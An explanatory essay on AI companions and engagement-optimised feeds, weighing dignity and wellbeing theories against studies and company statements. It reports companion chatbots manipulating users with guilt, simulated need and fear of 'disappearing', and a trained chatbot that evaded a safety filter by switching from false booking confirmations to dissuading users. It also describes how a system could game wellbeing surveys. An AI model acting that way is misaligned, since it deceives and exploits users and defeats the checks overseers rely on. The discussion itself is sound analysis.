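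In Christian teaching, people have dignity because God created them in his image, so it doesn't depend on intelligence or success. In *Antiqua et Nova*, a 2025 note on AI, the Vatican concluded that nobody should misrepresent an AI system as a person. Pope Leo XIV's *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026) is an encyclical, or formal papal letter, on "safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence". One of its warnings, as summarised in Axios' *5 ways Pope Leo says AI could warp humanity* (2026), is that the AI race could turn people into data points. At the launch, a speaker said that there is always more to a person than a record of successes, a set of data or a machine's imitation, according to USCCB's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* (2026).

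Under all four meanings, every person has the same dignity. If nobody can lose this dignity, it is unclear how an app could damage it. Rueda, Ausín and colleagues (2025) raise this problem in *Why dignity is a troubling concept for AI ethics*. They suggest that, read charitably, people who speak of a violation usually mean that someone was treated as if they had no dignity.

### Do companies treat users merely as means?

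Kant's best-known rule forbids treating people merely as means. One of his examples is a man who borrows money on a promise he doesn't intend to keep. The lender can't agree to this use of his money, because the trick only works while he expects repayment. Applied to engagement, the argument runs as follows:

1. The company uses a person's attention or attachment for an end of its own, such as revenue.
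2. It does this in a way the person could not share, because the method depends on her not knowing about it or having no say in it.
3. Using someone in a way she could not share is treating her merely as a means.
4. Treating a person merely as a means violates her dignity.

A feed paid for by advertising clearly fits premise 1, since advertisers pay for the user's attention. But so do a free newspaper and a passenger who uses a bus driver to get to work, so the argument depends mostly on premise 2. Most people know that advertisements pay for the feed, and they can accept that exchange even if the company cares only about money.

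Viewing that continues after a person has had enough is harder to accept. In one of the moreish feeds from Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the user watches three of the five items in an average session on impulse. If advertisements are spread evenly, those three items bring in 60% of the revenue. The user in the model foresees this and opens the app anyway, so in a sense she has accepted it. But the feed kept her there without her deciding to stay, and left her worse off. Premise 2 therefore seems true of features that a company adds because they keep people watching after they have had enough, and false of advertising in general.

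Premises 3 and 4 also need some care, because having a bad attitude towards someone is different from wronging them. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a gangster who sees a coffee seller as a mere means. He would rob her if it were worth the trouble, but he pays for his coffee, so he doesn't wrong her despite his attitude. Similarly, a company can run a harmless feed for cynical reasons, or use a method that wrongs people despite meaning well.

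**A companion sold by subscription** still earns the company more when users are more attached, although the arrangement looks more straightforward because the customer pays for what she wants, as she might pay a therapist. *Cruel companionship* (Muldoon and Parke, 2025) cites an estimate by the investment firm Ark Invest that companion apps make about three cents per hour of use from subscriptions, and could make five times as much with advertising like that on social media. At those rates, a user who chats two hours a day brings in about $1.80 a month, or $9 with advertising.

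Whether premise 2 holds depends on how the company sells the subscription. Muldoon and Parke describe users who received a voice message they had to pay to hear, with the text "Feels a bit intimate sending you a voice message for the first time". If the company added that it locks these messages because attached users are more likely to pay, the message would lose most of its appeal. A plainly stated monthly price would still appeal to users if the company explained it just as honestly.

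This test misses some kinds of pressure, because people can see through a tactic and still respond to it. Monti, Grünloh and Worthington (2026), in *Missing the human in AI*, kept diaries of about two weeks with Replika. One of them wasn't enjoying the app and knew how such systems work, but was so curious about what it was "typing" that they took half an hour to log off after their partner called them to dinner. The mere-means argument works best against concealment and less well against open pressure, which accounts of manipulation handle better.

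### Do users offend their own dignity?

People can also fail to respect themselves. *AI Mimicry and Human Dignity* (van der Rijt, Coelho Mollo and Vaassen, 2025) argues that this happens when users treat chatbots as persons. It starts from Darwall's view that when you tell a man to get off your foot, you assume he can understand a moral claim and could make one on you. If you grant the authority to make such claims to something that can't recognise yours, you place yourself beneath it. Chatbots can't recognise anyone's moral claims, but their apologies and first-person sentences encourage people to act as though they could.

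One comparison is between a chatbot and Incitatus, the horse that, according to legend, the emperor Caligula wanted to make consul. Having to heed the horse's "advice" would have humiliated the senators. A chatbot is more dangerous in one respect, because people can mistake its behaviour for recognition, which nobody does with a horse.

Van der Rijt and colleagues accept some uses of chatbots, such as asking for a weather forecast, which is like using a cash machine. Asking a chatbot to rearrange your week without neglecting your family is riskier, because it assumes that the chatbot can judge what counts as neglect. Complaining to a helpdesk chatbot is also a problem, because someone who complains wants a sincere acknowledgement as well as a refund. Companions are the worst case, since their whole purpose is to be treated as a friend or partner. Van der Rijt and colleagues accept that many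 users are knowingly pretending, but reply that the humanlike cues are hard to resist. They also accept that companions may relieve loneliness, but don't think this answers their objection, because putting one's interests above one's dignity is a typical failure of self-respect.

It is doubtful that treating something like a person amounts to submitting to it. A widow who talks to her husband at his grave doesn't lower herself, even though he can't answer. A user can say "please" to a chatbot and ask for its advice, then ignore the advice. The senators' humiliation also came from Caligula, who could have respected them and chose not to. No one is treating an adult who enjoys chatting with an AI companion at home that way.

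The argument that engagement-driven design violates dignity is more convincing when a company is responsible for the mistreatment. A railway that makes a chatbot the only way to complain denies passengers a hearing from anyone who could admit the fault. A companion chatbot that simulates needs can lead people to put those needs before their own, and Monti and colleagues cite a study of Reddit threads that found Replika users doing this. Their behaviour resembles submission, but the company that designed the needs deserves more blame than the person who responded kindly to them.

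### Is it wrong to ask for care that nothing can return?

Monti and colleagues also start from reciprocity, but draw on the ethics of care, a tradition that traces care to people's shared experience of need. Replika's website promises a "companion who cares". A user responds with real concern and confides real troubles to a system that has no needs of its own and can't be hurt. In return, the user gets an imitation of care, often with a request for payment. Monti and colleagues call this an indirect form of dehumanisation.

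They add that people who get used to AI companions may come to expect less of human friendship, or treat other people worse. They also say that institutions may replace human carers with software because it is cheaper.

In the diaries, one researcher chose a "regular" selfie and received a blurred "romantic" one with an invitation to upgrade. The same researcher began to feel sorry for the confused, apologetic character and bought it some jeans. But the diarists were three academics testing the free version in 2023, partly by trying to provoke it. Their experience shows that a companion can arouse sympathy in people who know it is an AI, though not that this sympathy damages anyone's dignity. The prediction about how users will treat other people rests largely on a correlation.

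People also commonly care without being cared for in return, and this is often admirable. A man may nurse a wife who no longer recognises him, and readers grieve for characters in novels. The novel is the closer comparison to Replika, because its characters cannot be hurt. The difference is that novelists do not tell readers that the heroine cares about them and will miss them if they stop reading. Heesen (2026) identifies a similar problem in *Considerations on AI-imitations of Humans from an Ethical Perspective*, and argues that people enter a conversation expecting the speaker to mean what she says, and that companies use that expectation to keep them talking and learn more about them.

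One-sided affection is not degrading in itself, but it is objectionable for a companion chatbot to promise care or to make demands in the name of care. Monti and colleagues allow for this view, accepting that companions may build some users' confidence. They also recommend chatbots that direct users back to other people, such as the mental health app Wysa, which offers access to human therapists.

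### Selling intimacy to lonely people

Muldoon and Parke focus more on the business behind AI companions. They borrow the term "cruel optimism" from the literary theorist Lauren Berlant, who used it for an attachment to something that promises happiness but stands in the way of it. A lonely person turns to an AI companion for relief, but the company earns more if she keeps needing it. Muldoon and Parke call this the engagement–wellbeing paradox.

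They describe three ways it could work. Constant affirmation makes the companion harder to give up. The company has one-sided control, since it can change a character's personality or add charges, while only the user can be hurt. Time with the companion may also replace the effort that human friendships need. They point to Replika advertisements aimed at lonely men and people with childhood trauma, and to a study of app reviews containing roughly 800 reports of characters that made unwanted sexual advances and ignored requests to stop.

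A defender of these companies could answer that people have always sold care. Therapists and nurses charge for it, and many of their clients are lonely. Pharmacists profit from illness without wanting anyone to stay ill. A dating app loses a customer when a couple settles down, but that incentive doesn't prove that the company tries to keep people single. Muldoon and Parke say that these dynamics don't affect every user, and the trials so far have found no measurable harm to emotional or social health from warmer chatbots.

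This reply refutes the idea that charging for comfort is degrading, but it doesn't address using the bond itself to sell. A therapist may charge for her time, but if she told a client that she would feel abandoned if he cancelled, or offered to be more affectionate for an extra fee, she would be abusing his trust. The locked voice message resembles what that therapist does.

### Does the word add anything?

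In her 2003 article *Dignity is a useless concept*, the bioethicist Ruth Macklin argued that appeals to dignity either restate a more precise idea, usually respect for people's autonomy, or are slogans. One of her examples was medical students practising procedures on people who had just died. She argued that a corpse has no autonomy to respect, and that if the practice is wrong, the relatives' feelings explain why better than the dignity of the dead does.

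Rueda and colleagues raise similar doubts about appeals to dignity in debates about AI. Writers have appealed to dignity both for and against care robots for older people. Writers have also claimed that sex robots would recognise the dignity of disabled people's sexual lives, and that they would offend the dignity of women. The European Union's AI Act uses the word six times without defining it. Monti and colleagues report that the explanatory notes to the Council of Europe's convention on AI warn against making AI humanlike "in a way which interferes with human dignity", but the warning doesn't tell designers which ways those are.

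Much of this criticism is fair. A guilt-inducing farewell is wrong mostly because it is manipulative, and adding that it violates dignity makes the complaint more forceful but no clearer.

In *Dignity, properly used, could be a useful construct in AI ethics*, Lamberton, Ruster and colleagues (2025) reply that imprecise use of the term is a reason to be more precise. They argue that people who appeal to dignity should say which kind they mean, and whether they are talking about what designers do or how users feel. They compare dignity to socioeconomic status, which depends on income, education and occupation but is not the same as any of them. Autonomy and equality may likewise each contribute to dignity without being able to replace it. They consider the concept useful when a system affects people in several ways at once and a single value would miss some of those effects.

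That is a reasonable defence, but their proposal to survey whether people feel that their dignity is respected needs caution. They say that this feeling may sometimes rank below aims such as efficiency. That trade-off is possible only because the surveys measure a feeling, since dignity in Kant's sense can't be traded off. Felt respect is also a poor target to optimise for. Kirk and colleagues' warm chatbots made people feel more understood without improving their health, and a flattering chatbot would probably score very well on felt respect. Low scores would still help to reveal problems.

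Santa Clara University's *Is Dignity a Bad Idea for AI Ethics* defends the word "dignity" on political grounds, citing its place in the United Nations Charter and human rights law. This is a good reason for diplomats to keep the word, but it is less helpful to someone deciding what an AI companion may write.

### What dignity forbids that autonomy and wellbeing allow

Suppose a companion app sends guilt-inducing messages to 20 dependent users, who then buy expensive upgrades. The money pays for a free service that 980 other people enjoy. Each of the 20 loses 30 points of wellbeing and each of the others gains one:

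980 × 1 − 20 × 30 = +380

A company that maximised total wellbeing would send the messages. Someone who cares about autonomy will object on behalf of the 20, but if autonomy is simply added to the total, a large enough benefit to everyone else could outweigh their autonomy too. Kant's idea that a person's worth has no equivalent explains why no benefit to others can do so. It forbids getting the benefit by exploiting the 20, but it doesn't forbid every change that leaves someone worse off, which would rule out nearly all changes.

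Waldron's idea of equal rank covers people who never use the app. Muldoon and Parke describe AI companions that offer race as a customisable trait and present femininity as docile and always available. A user may freely choose such a character, enjoy it and come to no harm. Women and members of the ethnic group depicted could still object that the company is selling a picture of them as servants. Macklin could reasonably call this a matter of equality, but it isn't a matter of the user's autonomy or wellbeing.

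Some cases remain unclear, such as a care home that uses a copy of a dead husband's voice to persuade a woman with advanced dementia to eat. She is calmer and eats better, and she may no longer be able to make the reflective choices that autonomy protects. One nurse might say the home treats her as someone who is no longer owed the truth, while another might say a peaceful meal does more for her dignity than fresh grief every evening. Kant's account bases dignity on the capacity to reason, so it fits her badly. The equal-rank and religious accounts clearly include her, but neither settles which nurse is right.

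### What companion users say for themselves

Many people with AI companions reject the idea that they have been degraded. In *Large Language Lovers*, Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026) analysed 41,867 posts and comments from a Reddit forum about AI partners, surveyed 43 people and interviewed 13. The communities objected to the word "user" because they felt it belittled their relationships.

None of the 13 interviewees had set out to find a romantic AI partner. Many first used AI for job applications or creative writing. Six mentioned past trauma, and eight volunteered that they were autistic or had ADHD, which they often gave as a reason the relationship suited them. One called the relationship "the most healing one that I had until now, in my life". Another loved her companion while "knowing that he's not human and he doesn't love me back", and had no problem with that.

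These people can use the self-respect argument against their critics. If dignity includes the standing to make claims on others, an adult who understands what a chatbot is can claim the right to run her own private life. Telling her that she is debasing herself, or pitying her as a victim, dismisses her judgement without hearing her reasons. Forum members who discussed whether their companions showed signs of inner life were told "you're mentally ill, go touch grass", which seems a clearer insult to their dignity than anything their companions did.

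The objection works well against contempt and pity, but less well against criticism of companies. Lee and colleagues recruited people from communities that support these relationships, so they would have missed most of those who left with regrets. Some interviewees also described companions that expressed reluctance to end conversations or fear of "disappearing", and these displays often strengthened the bond. A person can value the relationship as a whole without having agreed to everything that keeps them in it.

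Their strongest complaints were about control. About a third of the forum discussions concerned changes to the underlying models or ways to cope with them. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, some people described their companions as "lobotomized" or "censored". Others preferred the new model, one because it was "no longer mindlessly sycophantic". A company may have good reasons to change or withdraw a model, including safety, but respect for these users still requires it to warn them, explain the change and let them keep their records.

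### A limit on methods

To protect dignity, a designer can exclude some methods first and then choose the best of the remaining options, however high an excluded one would have scored. Subtracting points for dignity violations from an engagement score doesn't give the same protection. Suppose a guilt-inducing farewell gains 6 points for engagement and loses 5 for dignity. The system sends it because the net score is positive. Raising the penalty to 7 blocks that message, but the system would still send one that gains 8. Any finite penalty lets enough engagement outweigh the user's dignity, a trade-off Kant ruled out.

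The arguments above support excluding a few practices. A company should not use a method that would fail if users knew the reason for it. It should not present a system as caring about people, or simulate hurt and need, to keep them in the app or get them to pay. It should not fund benefits for most users by exploiting a vulnerable few, or leave people with a serious complaint no way to reach a human. Role-play that a user requests, such as rehearsing an argument with an angry parent, breaks none of these rules.

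A written rule doesn't stop a system from learning to break it. If a company trains a second model to detect forbidden messages, that detector is another proxy, and the system can learn to get around it. Williams and colleagues' chatbot got past such a filter by switching from false booking confirmations to talking people out of their trips. The limit therefore also has to cover the company's decisions about what to reward in training, what to check for before release, and whether to withdraw a version that breaks the rules even though people use it more.

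A company that respects its users' dignity still has to decide what its app should optimise for. An honest app might waste an hour of someone's evening without violating anyone's dignity.

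## Could an AI system aim at its users' wellbeing instead?

A company could try to optimise its app for users' wellbeing directly. It would first have to decide what wellbeing is, because that determines what to measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sorts the main theories into three families. Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. Desire theorists hold that it goes well when the person living it gets what they want. Objective-list theorists hold that some things, such as friendship and knowledge, are good for people for reasons beyond pleasure or desire.

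Imagine a user called Daniel, who moved to a new town after a divorce. At first he wanted to make friends, but the few people he invited out made excuses. He now talks to an AI companion for two hours every evening, knowing that it is software. His average mood has risen from 4 out of 10 to 7, and he says he no longer wants friends, but nobody in the town would notice if he fell ill.

### Pleasure

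The philosopher Jeremy Bentham thought the value of a pleasure depended on how intense it was and how long it lasted. A system built on this idea would ask people at random times of day how they feel and add up the answers. Daniel's companion is a success by that measure.

But a hedonist has to count all of a person's life, including the parts a company never measures. Suppose a Thursday evening with the companion gives Daniel 3 points of pleasure. A Thursday at the local walking club would give him minus 1 point in each of the first ten weeks, while he knows nobody, and 5 points each week after that.

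| Thursdays so far | Total with the companion | Total at the walking club |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 36 | 0 |
| 30 | 90 | 90 |
| 52 | 156 | 200 |

A three-month trial would favour the companion and a year-long one would favour the club, even if pleasure is all that matters.

The best-known argument that things matter besides how our lives feel is the philosopher Robert Nozick's *The Experience Machine* (1974). He imagined a machine that could give you any experience you wanted, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while you floated in a tank and believed it was all real. Nozick thought we would refuse to plug in for life because we want to do things and be a certain kind of person, not just feel as if we do. In 1989 he added that few of us would wish our children a happy life in which their friends only pretended to admire them.

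Unlike someone in Nozick's tank, Daniel knows what he is talking to and logs off after two hours. Nozick also allowed that the machine's pleasures might be "quite acceptable in limited doses". But Daniel's mood score of 7 doesn't distinguish pleasure in the jokes and the talk about history, which doesn't depend on anything false, from pleasure in being loved, which probably does.

Hedonists can reply that our reluctance to plug in may be only a bias towards the lives we already have (New Statesman, 2025). They can also argue that people may get more pleasure from friendship if they value it for its own sake, so hedonism can explain why we hold beliefs that seem to contradict it (Stanford Encyclopedia). Mood is therefore still reasonable to measure, but a company that measures nothing else is assuming that hedonism is right.

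### Satisfied desires

Desire theories hold that wellbeing consists in getting what you want, and someone who wants a friend doesn't get one just by feeling as though he has one. Choices are easier to observe than pleasures, which is partly why economists came to favour these theories and why platforms count clicks.

The simplest desire theories of wellbeing count every satisfied desire as a benefit. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a free drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong craving every morning, which another dose relieves. Someone who takes it satisfies a strong desire every day but is no better off. A notification that creates an urge to check an app is a much milder case, and a system that counted satisfied urges as wellbeing would send more notifications.

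Philosophers have therefore given priority to desires about one's life as a whole, or to those a person would have if fully informed. A system could ask people what sort of life they want. A year ago Daniel would have said he wanted friends, but now he says he doesn't, so by his own account he has what he wants.

Jon Elster calls this kind of change an adaptive preference in *Sour Grapes* (1983), a book named after the fable of a fox that decides the grapes it can't reach are sour. He asks why satisfying people's wants should be the standard of justice if their lack of options shaped those wants. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that Elster thinks this change happens unconsciously, to relieve the discomfort of wanting something out of reach. It can also lead people to report more wellbeing than their circumstances warrant. Part of Daniel's rise from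 4 to 7 may come from the relief of giving up.

Nussbaum (2001), in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, argues that some existing preferences are bad grounds for policy, including many that women have formed about their own lives under male power. But her political goal is capability, meaning that people are really able to have the important goods and are free to turn them down. An app with this aim would make sure that Daniel knew about the walking club and could get there, and would then accept his decision.

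Some adaptation is sensible. A runner with a ruined knee can come to love swimming without fooling herself. In *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009), Bruckner argues that many such preferences are fully rational, and that whether one is depends on how the person appraises it. Daniel, however, may still prefer friends to software and deny it only because he thinks he can't have any. Asking him whether he wants friends won't reveal this, but offering him a lift to the club on Thursday might, though he could refuse out of shyness.

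### Objective goods

Under an objective-list theory, the system would need to find out whether Daniel has anyone to ring in an emergency, whether he is learning anything and whether he runs his own life. He might do well on knowledge, given all the history, but he lacks friendship, and his contentment doesn't make up for it.

| Theory | What to measure | Verdict on Daniel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pleasure | Mood throughout the day, over years | Good so far, but the club might be better |
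| Satisfied desires | What he wants from life, and whether he has it | Good if his change of mind is sound |
| Objective goods | Friends, knowledge, achievement, control of his life | Poor on friendship |

Critics call such lists elitist, because they imply that something can be good for people who neither want nor enjoy it. One reply is a hybrid theory, on which friendship improves a person's life only if they enjoy or want it. On that view, pushing Daniel into a club he hated would do him no good. The list can also include autonomy, which is a reason not to push him at all.

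### Psychological needs

Self-determination theory, which the psychologists Richard Ryan and Edward Deci developed, offers a shorter list with research behind it. It holds that everyone has three basic psychological needs, defined in *Testing the METUX Model in Higher Education* roughly as follows:

- **Autonomy** is the need to feel that one's actions are one's own choice. This is narrower than governing one's life, since people can feel in charge and be mistaken.
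- **Competence** is the need to feel effective, for example by mastering a task that is neither too easy nor too hard.
- **Relatedness** is the need to belong, to feel cared for and to give something to others.

*Designing for Motivation, Engagement and Wellbeing in Digital Experience* (Peters, Calvo and Ryan, 2018) turned the theory into METUX, a model for designers. Designers use it to ask whether a product supports or frustrates each need at several levels, from the interface and the tasks people do with it to their lives as a whole.

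The model is useful because of its levels. Daniel's app lets him choose the topic, explains things at his pace and makes him feel cared for, so it does well at the first two levels. But relatedness also includes contributing to others, and in his life as a whole Daniel contributes to nobody. This would not show up in a questionnaire about the app, but it might in one about his week.

Peters and colleagues expect designs that meet these needs to increase both engagement and wellbeing. That would suit companies, but engagement can also increase without wellbeing improving. Kirk and colleagues' warm chatbots, for example, gained appeal without improving users' emotional or social health.

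### What people would choose on reflection

A company could avoid choosing between these theories by aiming at each user's reflective preferences. Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, propose this as the goal for software that helps people make decisions. They borrow the term "reflective equilibrium" from John Rawls, and use it for the choice a person would make after carefully considering all the information available at the time. If D is what someone actually chooses and D* is their considered choice, then

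error = D − D*

Someone who trusts revealed preferences assumes the error in people's choices is close to zero. Someone who designs a nudge, such as a default setting, assumes most people err in the same direction. Ordinary recommender systems rely on errors averaging out among similar people. Ludwig and colleagues think errors can differ from person to person and don't cancel out.

Suppose Daniel would choose eight hours a week with his AI companion if he thought it over, and Amina, who is housebound, would choose five. The company sends everyone a reminder that cuts their use by two hours a week.

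| | Hours now | Considered choice | Error now | Error after the reminder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Daniel | 14 | 8 | +6 | +4 |
| Amina | 3 | 5 | −2 | −4 |

The reminder helps Daniel and harms Amina by the same amount. A company that reported only that use fell by four hours could present the result as progress.

Ludwig and colleagues prefer tools that help each person work out what to do. Their example is Save More Tomorrow, an American retirement scheme in which employees could talk through their finances with an adviser. Of 315 employees, 286 wanted the help. Among those who met the adviser, 28% raised their savings at once, 56% arranged to do so from their next pay rise, and 16% made no increase. An AI system could offer the same kind of conversation to far more people, and could help them decide how to spend their evenings as well as how to save for retirement.

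Nobody can observe D* directly. Ludwig and colleagues suggest showing a small random sample of users new framings and suggestions and checking whether their decisions remain stable. They call this measure imperfect, and adaptive preferences show why. Daniel might turn down every suggestion because he has thought hard about friendship or because he has given up on it. If a company rewarded its system for stable decisions, the system could also learn to make people stubborn.

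*Design Sketches* (2026), a self-described rough note from the research organisation Forethought, applies a similar idea to feeds. Its recommender would aim to show people things they are still glad to have seen weeks later. It would learn from ratings given a few days after viewing, what people are drawn to, what they were glad to do instead, and occasional longer interviews. Checking these sources against one another would keep the system from doing well by exploiting just one. Users could also ask for "something light but not mindless".

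Forethought acknowledges that people may struggle to say which posts were worthwhile, and that a system needs data it is unlikely to attract until it is already good. Platforms that depend on advertising may also resist. Forethought's main hope is that people would, on reflection, prefer such a feed. That is plausible, but people don't always choose apps reflectively, and unreflective choice is the problem the feed is meant to solve.

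### The case against aiming at preferences

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that even informed preferences are the wrong target for an assistant that someone uses for years. If preferences changed only because people learned facts, the assistant could aim at what they would want if they knew more. But preferences also drift, and they change when people take up new ways of life or adapt to oppressive or addictive surroundings. The later preferences are then no better informed than the earlier ones, so more information can't settle which the assistant should serve. An assistant that serves whatever the person currently wants may be rewarded for changing those wants. Some options may also be impossible to rank, so the person would have no preference between them for the assistant to serve.

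Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system aim to meet the standards of its role instead. A good assistant, for example, admits that it may have misread what someone values. It helps with a hard choice without pretending to know the answer, lets people's values change without manipulating them, and respects the interests of others. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that much existing training already works this way, since judges usually rate whether an answer is helpful or harmless, not whether they personally want it.

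This makes the target easier to check. We can see that Daniel's companion told him about the walking club once and didn't sulk when he went, without knowing what he would want on ideal reflection. But people agree much less about what makes a good artificial friend than about what makes a good assistant. Should Daniel's companion keep encouraging him to see other people after he has asked it to stop? Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone affected to negotiate such standards, so they don't answer the question themselves.

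### Sparse answers, slow effects and gaming

Any of these targets needs information that companies mostly lack. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) treats users' settings as the best evidence of what they want in the long run, but notes that only a fraction of people use them and that surveys usually reach few users. The people who answer surveys may also differ from those who don't. Suppose 900 users are glad they use an app and 100 regret it. If 10% of the glad users answer a survey but only 2% of the regretful ones do, because most of them have stopped opening the app, the company hears from 90 glad users and 2 regretful ones. It concludes that 98% are satisfied when the true figure is 90%.

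The effects on wellbeing are also slow to appear, as in the example of Thursdays at the walking club. An app may go through many versions in the year it takes a friendship to form. Engineers would probably train a model to predict later wellbeing from early signs, but the system would then be optimising another proxy instead of wellbeing itself.

A system can raise a wellbeing score without helping anyone. If the app asks about mood after each chat, the companion can learn to end with a compliment. If it asks about life satisfaction, the companion can teach Daniel to lower his hopes to match his life, so that he reports more satisfaction although his life hasn't improved. This is worse than ordinary gaming of a metric, because the system would be rewarded for producing adaptive preferences.

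### Who decides what is good for the user?

A company that noticed Daniel's lack of friends might cut his sessions short or keep bringing up the club. He could fairly object that the company has no right to interfere with how he spends his evenings. Ludwig and colleagues add that although less screen time is good on average, it would be bad for someone who needs that time to claim benefits.

Any design will influence how Daniel spends his evening, but that doesn't entitle the company to impose its own idea of a good life. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that a theory of wellbeing implies nothing about whether to interfere in someone's life. The company can believe that Daniel would be better off with friends and still think it has no right to push him.

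A chatbot can put this into practice by giving users control. It can ask them what they want from it when they start, and again every few months, which should reach more people than a settings page. Daniel might ask for company until ten o'clock and a mention of local events once a week. The company still has some influence, because it writes the questions. Ekstrand and Razi (2025) similarly argue that designers of recommender systems remain the judges of what serves users, even after careful research, and suggest involving users in the design work itself.

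The company could also use wellbeing as a check on some other target. It would build the companion to do what users ask, give a new version to a random group, and survey that group and a comparison group some months later. If the new version left people worse off, the company would withdraw it. Sparse surveys are good enough because the company needs only group averages. With 2,000 answers from each group, it would usually detect a difference of about 0.09 standard deviations. The company would never reward the companion for survey answers, so the companion would have much less opportunity to learn how to influence them.

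However, a few users can be seriously harmed without much change in the average. If 2% of users became worse off by a full standard deviation, the average would fall by only 0.02 standard deviations, and the company would probably miss it. It would need to survey lonely people and heavy users separately and in larger numbers. It also couldn't test dozens of versions and keep the one with the highest score, because it would then be optimising for the test instead of using it as a check.

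### What OpenAI and Anthropic say they aim at

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) says the company cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether you leave "having done what you came for". It says that less time in ChatGPT is often a sign that it worked. It also announced reminders to take a break during long sessions, and said that ChatGPT should help someone think through whether to leave a partner rather than give them an answer.

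OpenAI also pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes as a sign of usefulness, and it expects people it helps to subscribe. But return visits are a form of engagement, and a companion that made Daniel feel needed would score well on this measure. OpenAI gave no figures for how often people finish what they came to do, or for how much weight it gives that relative to return visits.

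Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the character and conduct Anthropic wants from its Claude models, and the company uses it to train them. Anthropic says people should return to Claude as they would to a trusted friend, because it does them good, not because they feel compelled to. Claude should not encourage heavy use or reliance that isn't in a person's interest, and acceptable reliance is the kind a person "would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

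This combines reflective preference with the standards of a role, that of a good friend. To avoid imposing its own idea of the good, Anthropic points Claude to what people have generally learned about being a positive presence in someone's life. People tend to see flattery and fostering isolation as corrosive, and moralising as disrespectful. These lessons conflict in Daniel's case, because a friend would fail him by never mentioning his isolation but would be moralising if they mentioned it every night. Anthropic leaves the balance to Claude's judgement, which lets Claude adapt to the situation but makes it hard to say in advance what would count as a failure.

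OpenAI describes measures of success for a product, and Anthropic describes how it wants a model to behave. Neither document shows how the company scores answers in training or which results decide whether it releases a new version. Anthropic concedes that Claude may not always live up to its document and promises to report where Claude falls short, for example in its models' system cards, but readers of those reports depend on what the company chose to test.

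Outsiders can test how a chatbot behaves. They can say goodbye to it a few hundred times, as De Freitas and colleagues did with companion apps, or play a user like Daniel for several weeks and record whether it ever mentions other people. The Knight-Georgetown Institute recommends independent surveys of regret and loss of self-control, which don't need a company's permission. Such surveys could show that many people regret their time with ChatGPT or Claude, but researchers would need the companies' own experiments to find out whether a particular change to the product caused the regret.

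## What happens when feeds are ranked by something other than engagement?

Researchers who can't run experiments inside a company can build a small recommender of their own or alter a real feed after it reaches a volunteer's browser. They have tried both on thousands of people, with mixed results.

### Recommending what people ideally want to read

In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) first showed 898 people 52 posts about news articles. They rated how much they actually wanted to read each article and how much they would ideally want to. The researchers then trained models to predict both ratings for ten of the articles from a person's reactions to the other 42.

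In the main experiment, 6,488 new people reacted to the 42 posts and received one recommendation from the remaining ten. Each person was randomly assigned to get the article the models predicted they would actually most want, the one the models predicted they would ideally most want, or any of the ten. The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the two predictions differed. For example, the "ideal" recommender was more likely to pick personal finance tips, while the "actual" recommender was more likely to pick a paternity scandal. Scores in the table are on a seven-point scale.

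| | Matched to actual preferences | Matched to ideal preferences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Thought the company had their interests at heart | 3.43 | 4.00 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

People with "ideal" recommendations also said they would pay 19% more per month for the service, even though they clicked less. A company that chose its recommender by clicks alone would have dropped the one its users valued more.

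The benefit would probably be smaller on a real feed, where people can scroll past articles they don't want to read. In the experiment, everyone had to read the recommended article, even if they had chosen not to. A rough way to adjust for this is to multiply the number of people who chose to read by how far each "better off" score is above the bottom of the scale. Out of 100 people, that gives 52 × 2.20 = 114 for actual preferences and 40 × 2.91 = 116 for ideal ones, which is almost no difference. Questionnaire points don't really add up like this, but recommending more worthwhile articles does less good if fewer people read them.

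The "ideal" ratings were also stated preferences, given quickly in a survey, so they may partly reflect what people think they ought to read. Each person read only one article and gave their verdict straight afterwards.

### Moving hostile posts down the feed

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, worked with real feeds on X, without the company's help. Their browser extension works in three steps:

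1. When a volunteer opens the "For You" feed, the extension intercepts the posts and sends them to the researchers' server.
2. A language model picks out the political posts and checks each one for eight features, such as hostility to the other party, support for political violence or opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post with at least four of them counts as hostile.
3. The server sends the feed back in a new order, with the hostile posts much further down, and the browser displays it.

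This takes about three seconds when the feed first opens. The control group had the same delay, so the delay can't explain any difference between the groups.

The 1,256 participants were American Democrats and Republicans who used X in the summer of 2024. According to *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, about a tenth of the posts they normally saw were hostile by this definition. In one experiment, the extension moved hostile posts down in participants' feeds for a week. In a parallel experiment, it added hostile posts that it had collected from other participants' feeds.

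People rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.11 points warmer than their control group afterwards, and those who saw more were 2.48 points colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare the first figure to three years of the long-run rise in American partisan hostility. That comparison makes the result sound more exact than it is, because the margin of error runs from 0.15 to 4.06 points, equivalent to between about ten weeks and nearly six years of that rise. Nobody checked whether the change lasted beyond the day after the experiment.

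People shown fewer hostile posts also reported feeling less angry (by about 5 points out of 100) and less sad (by about 4) in short surveys inside the feed. When the researchers asked afterwards about the whole week, they found no significant difference.

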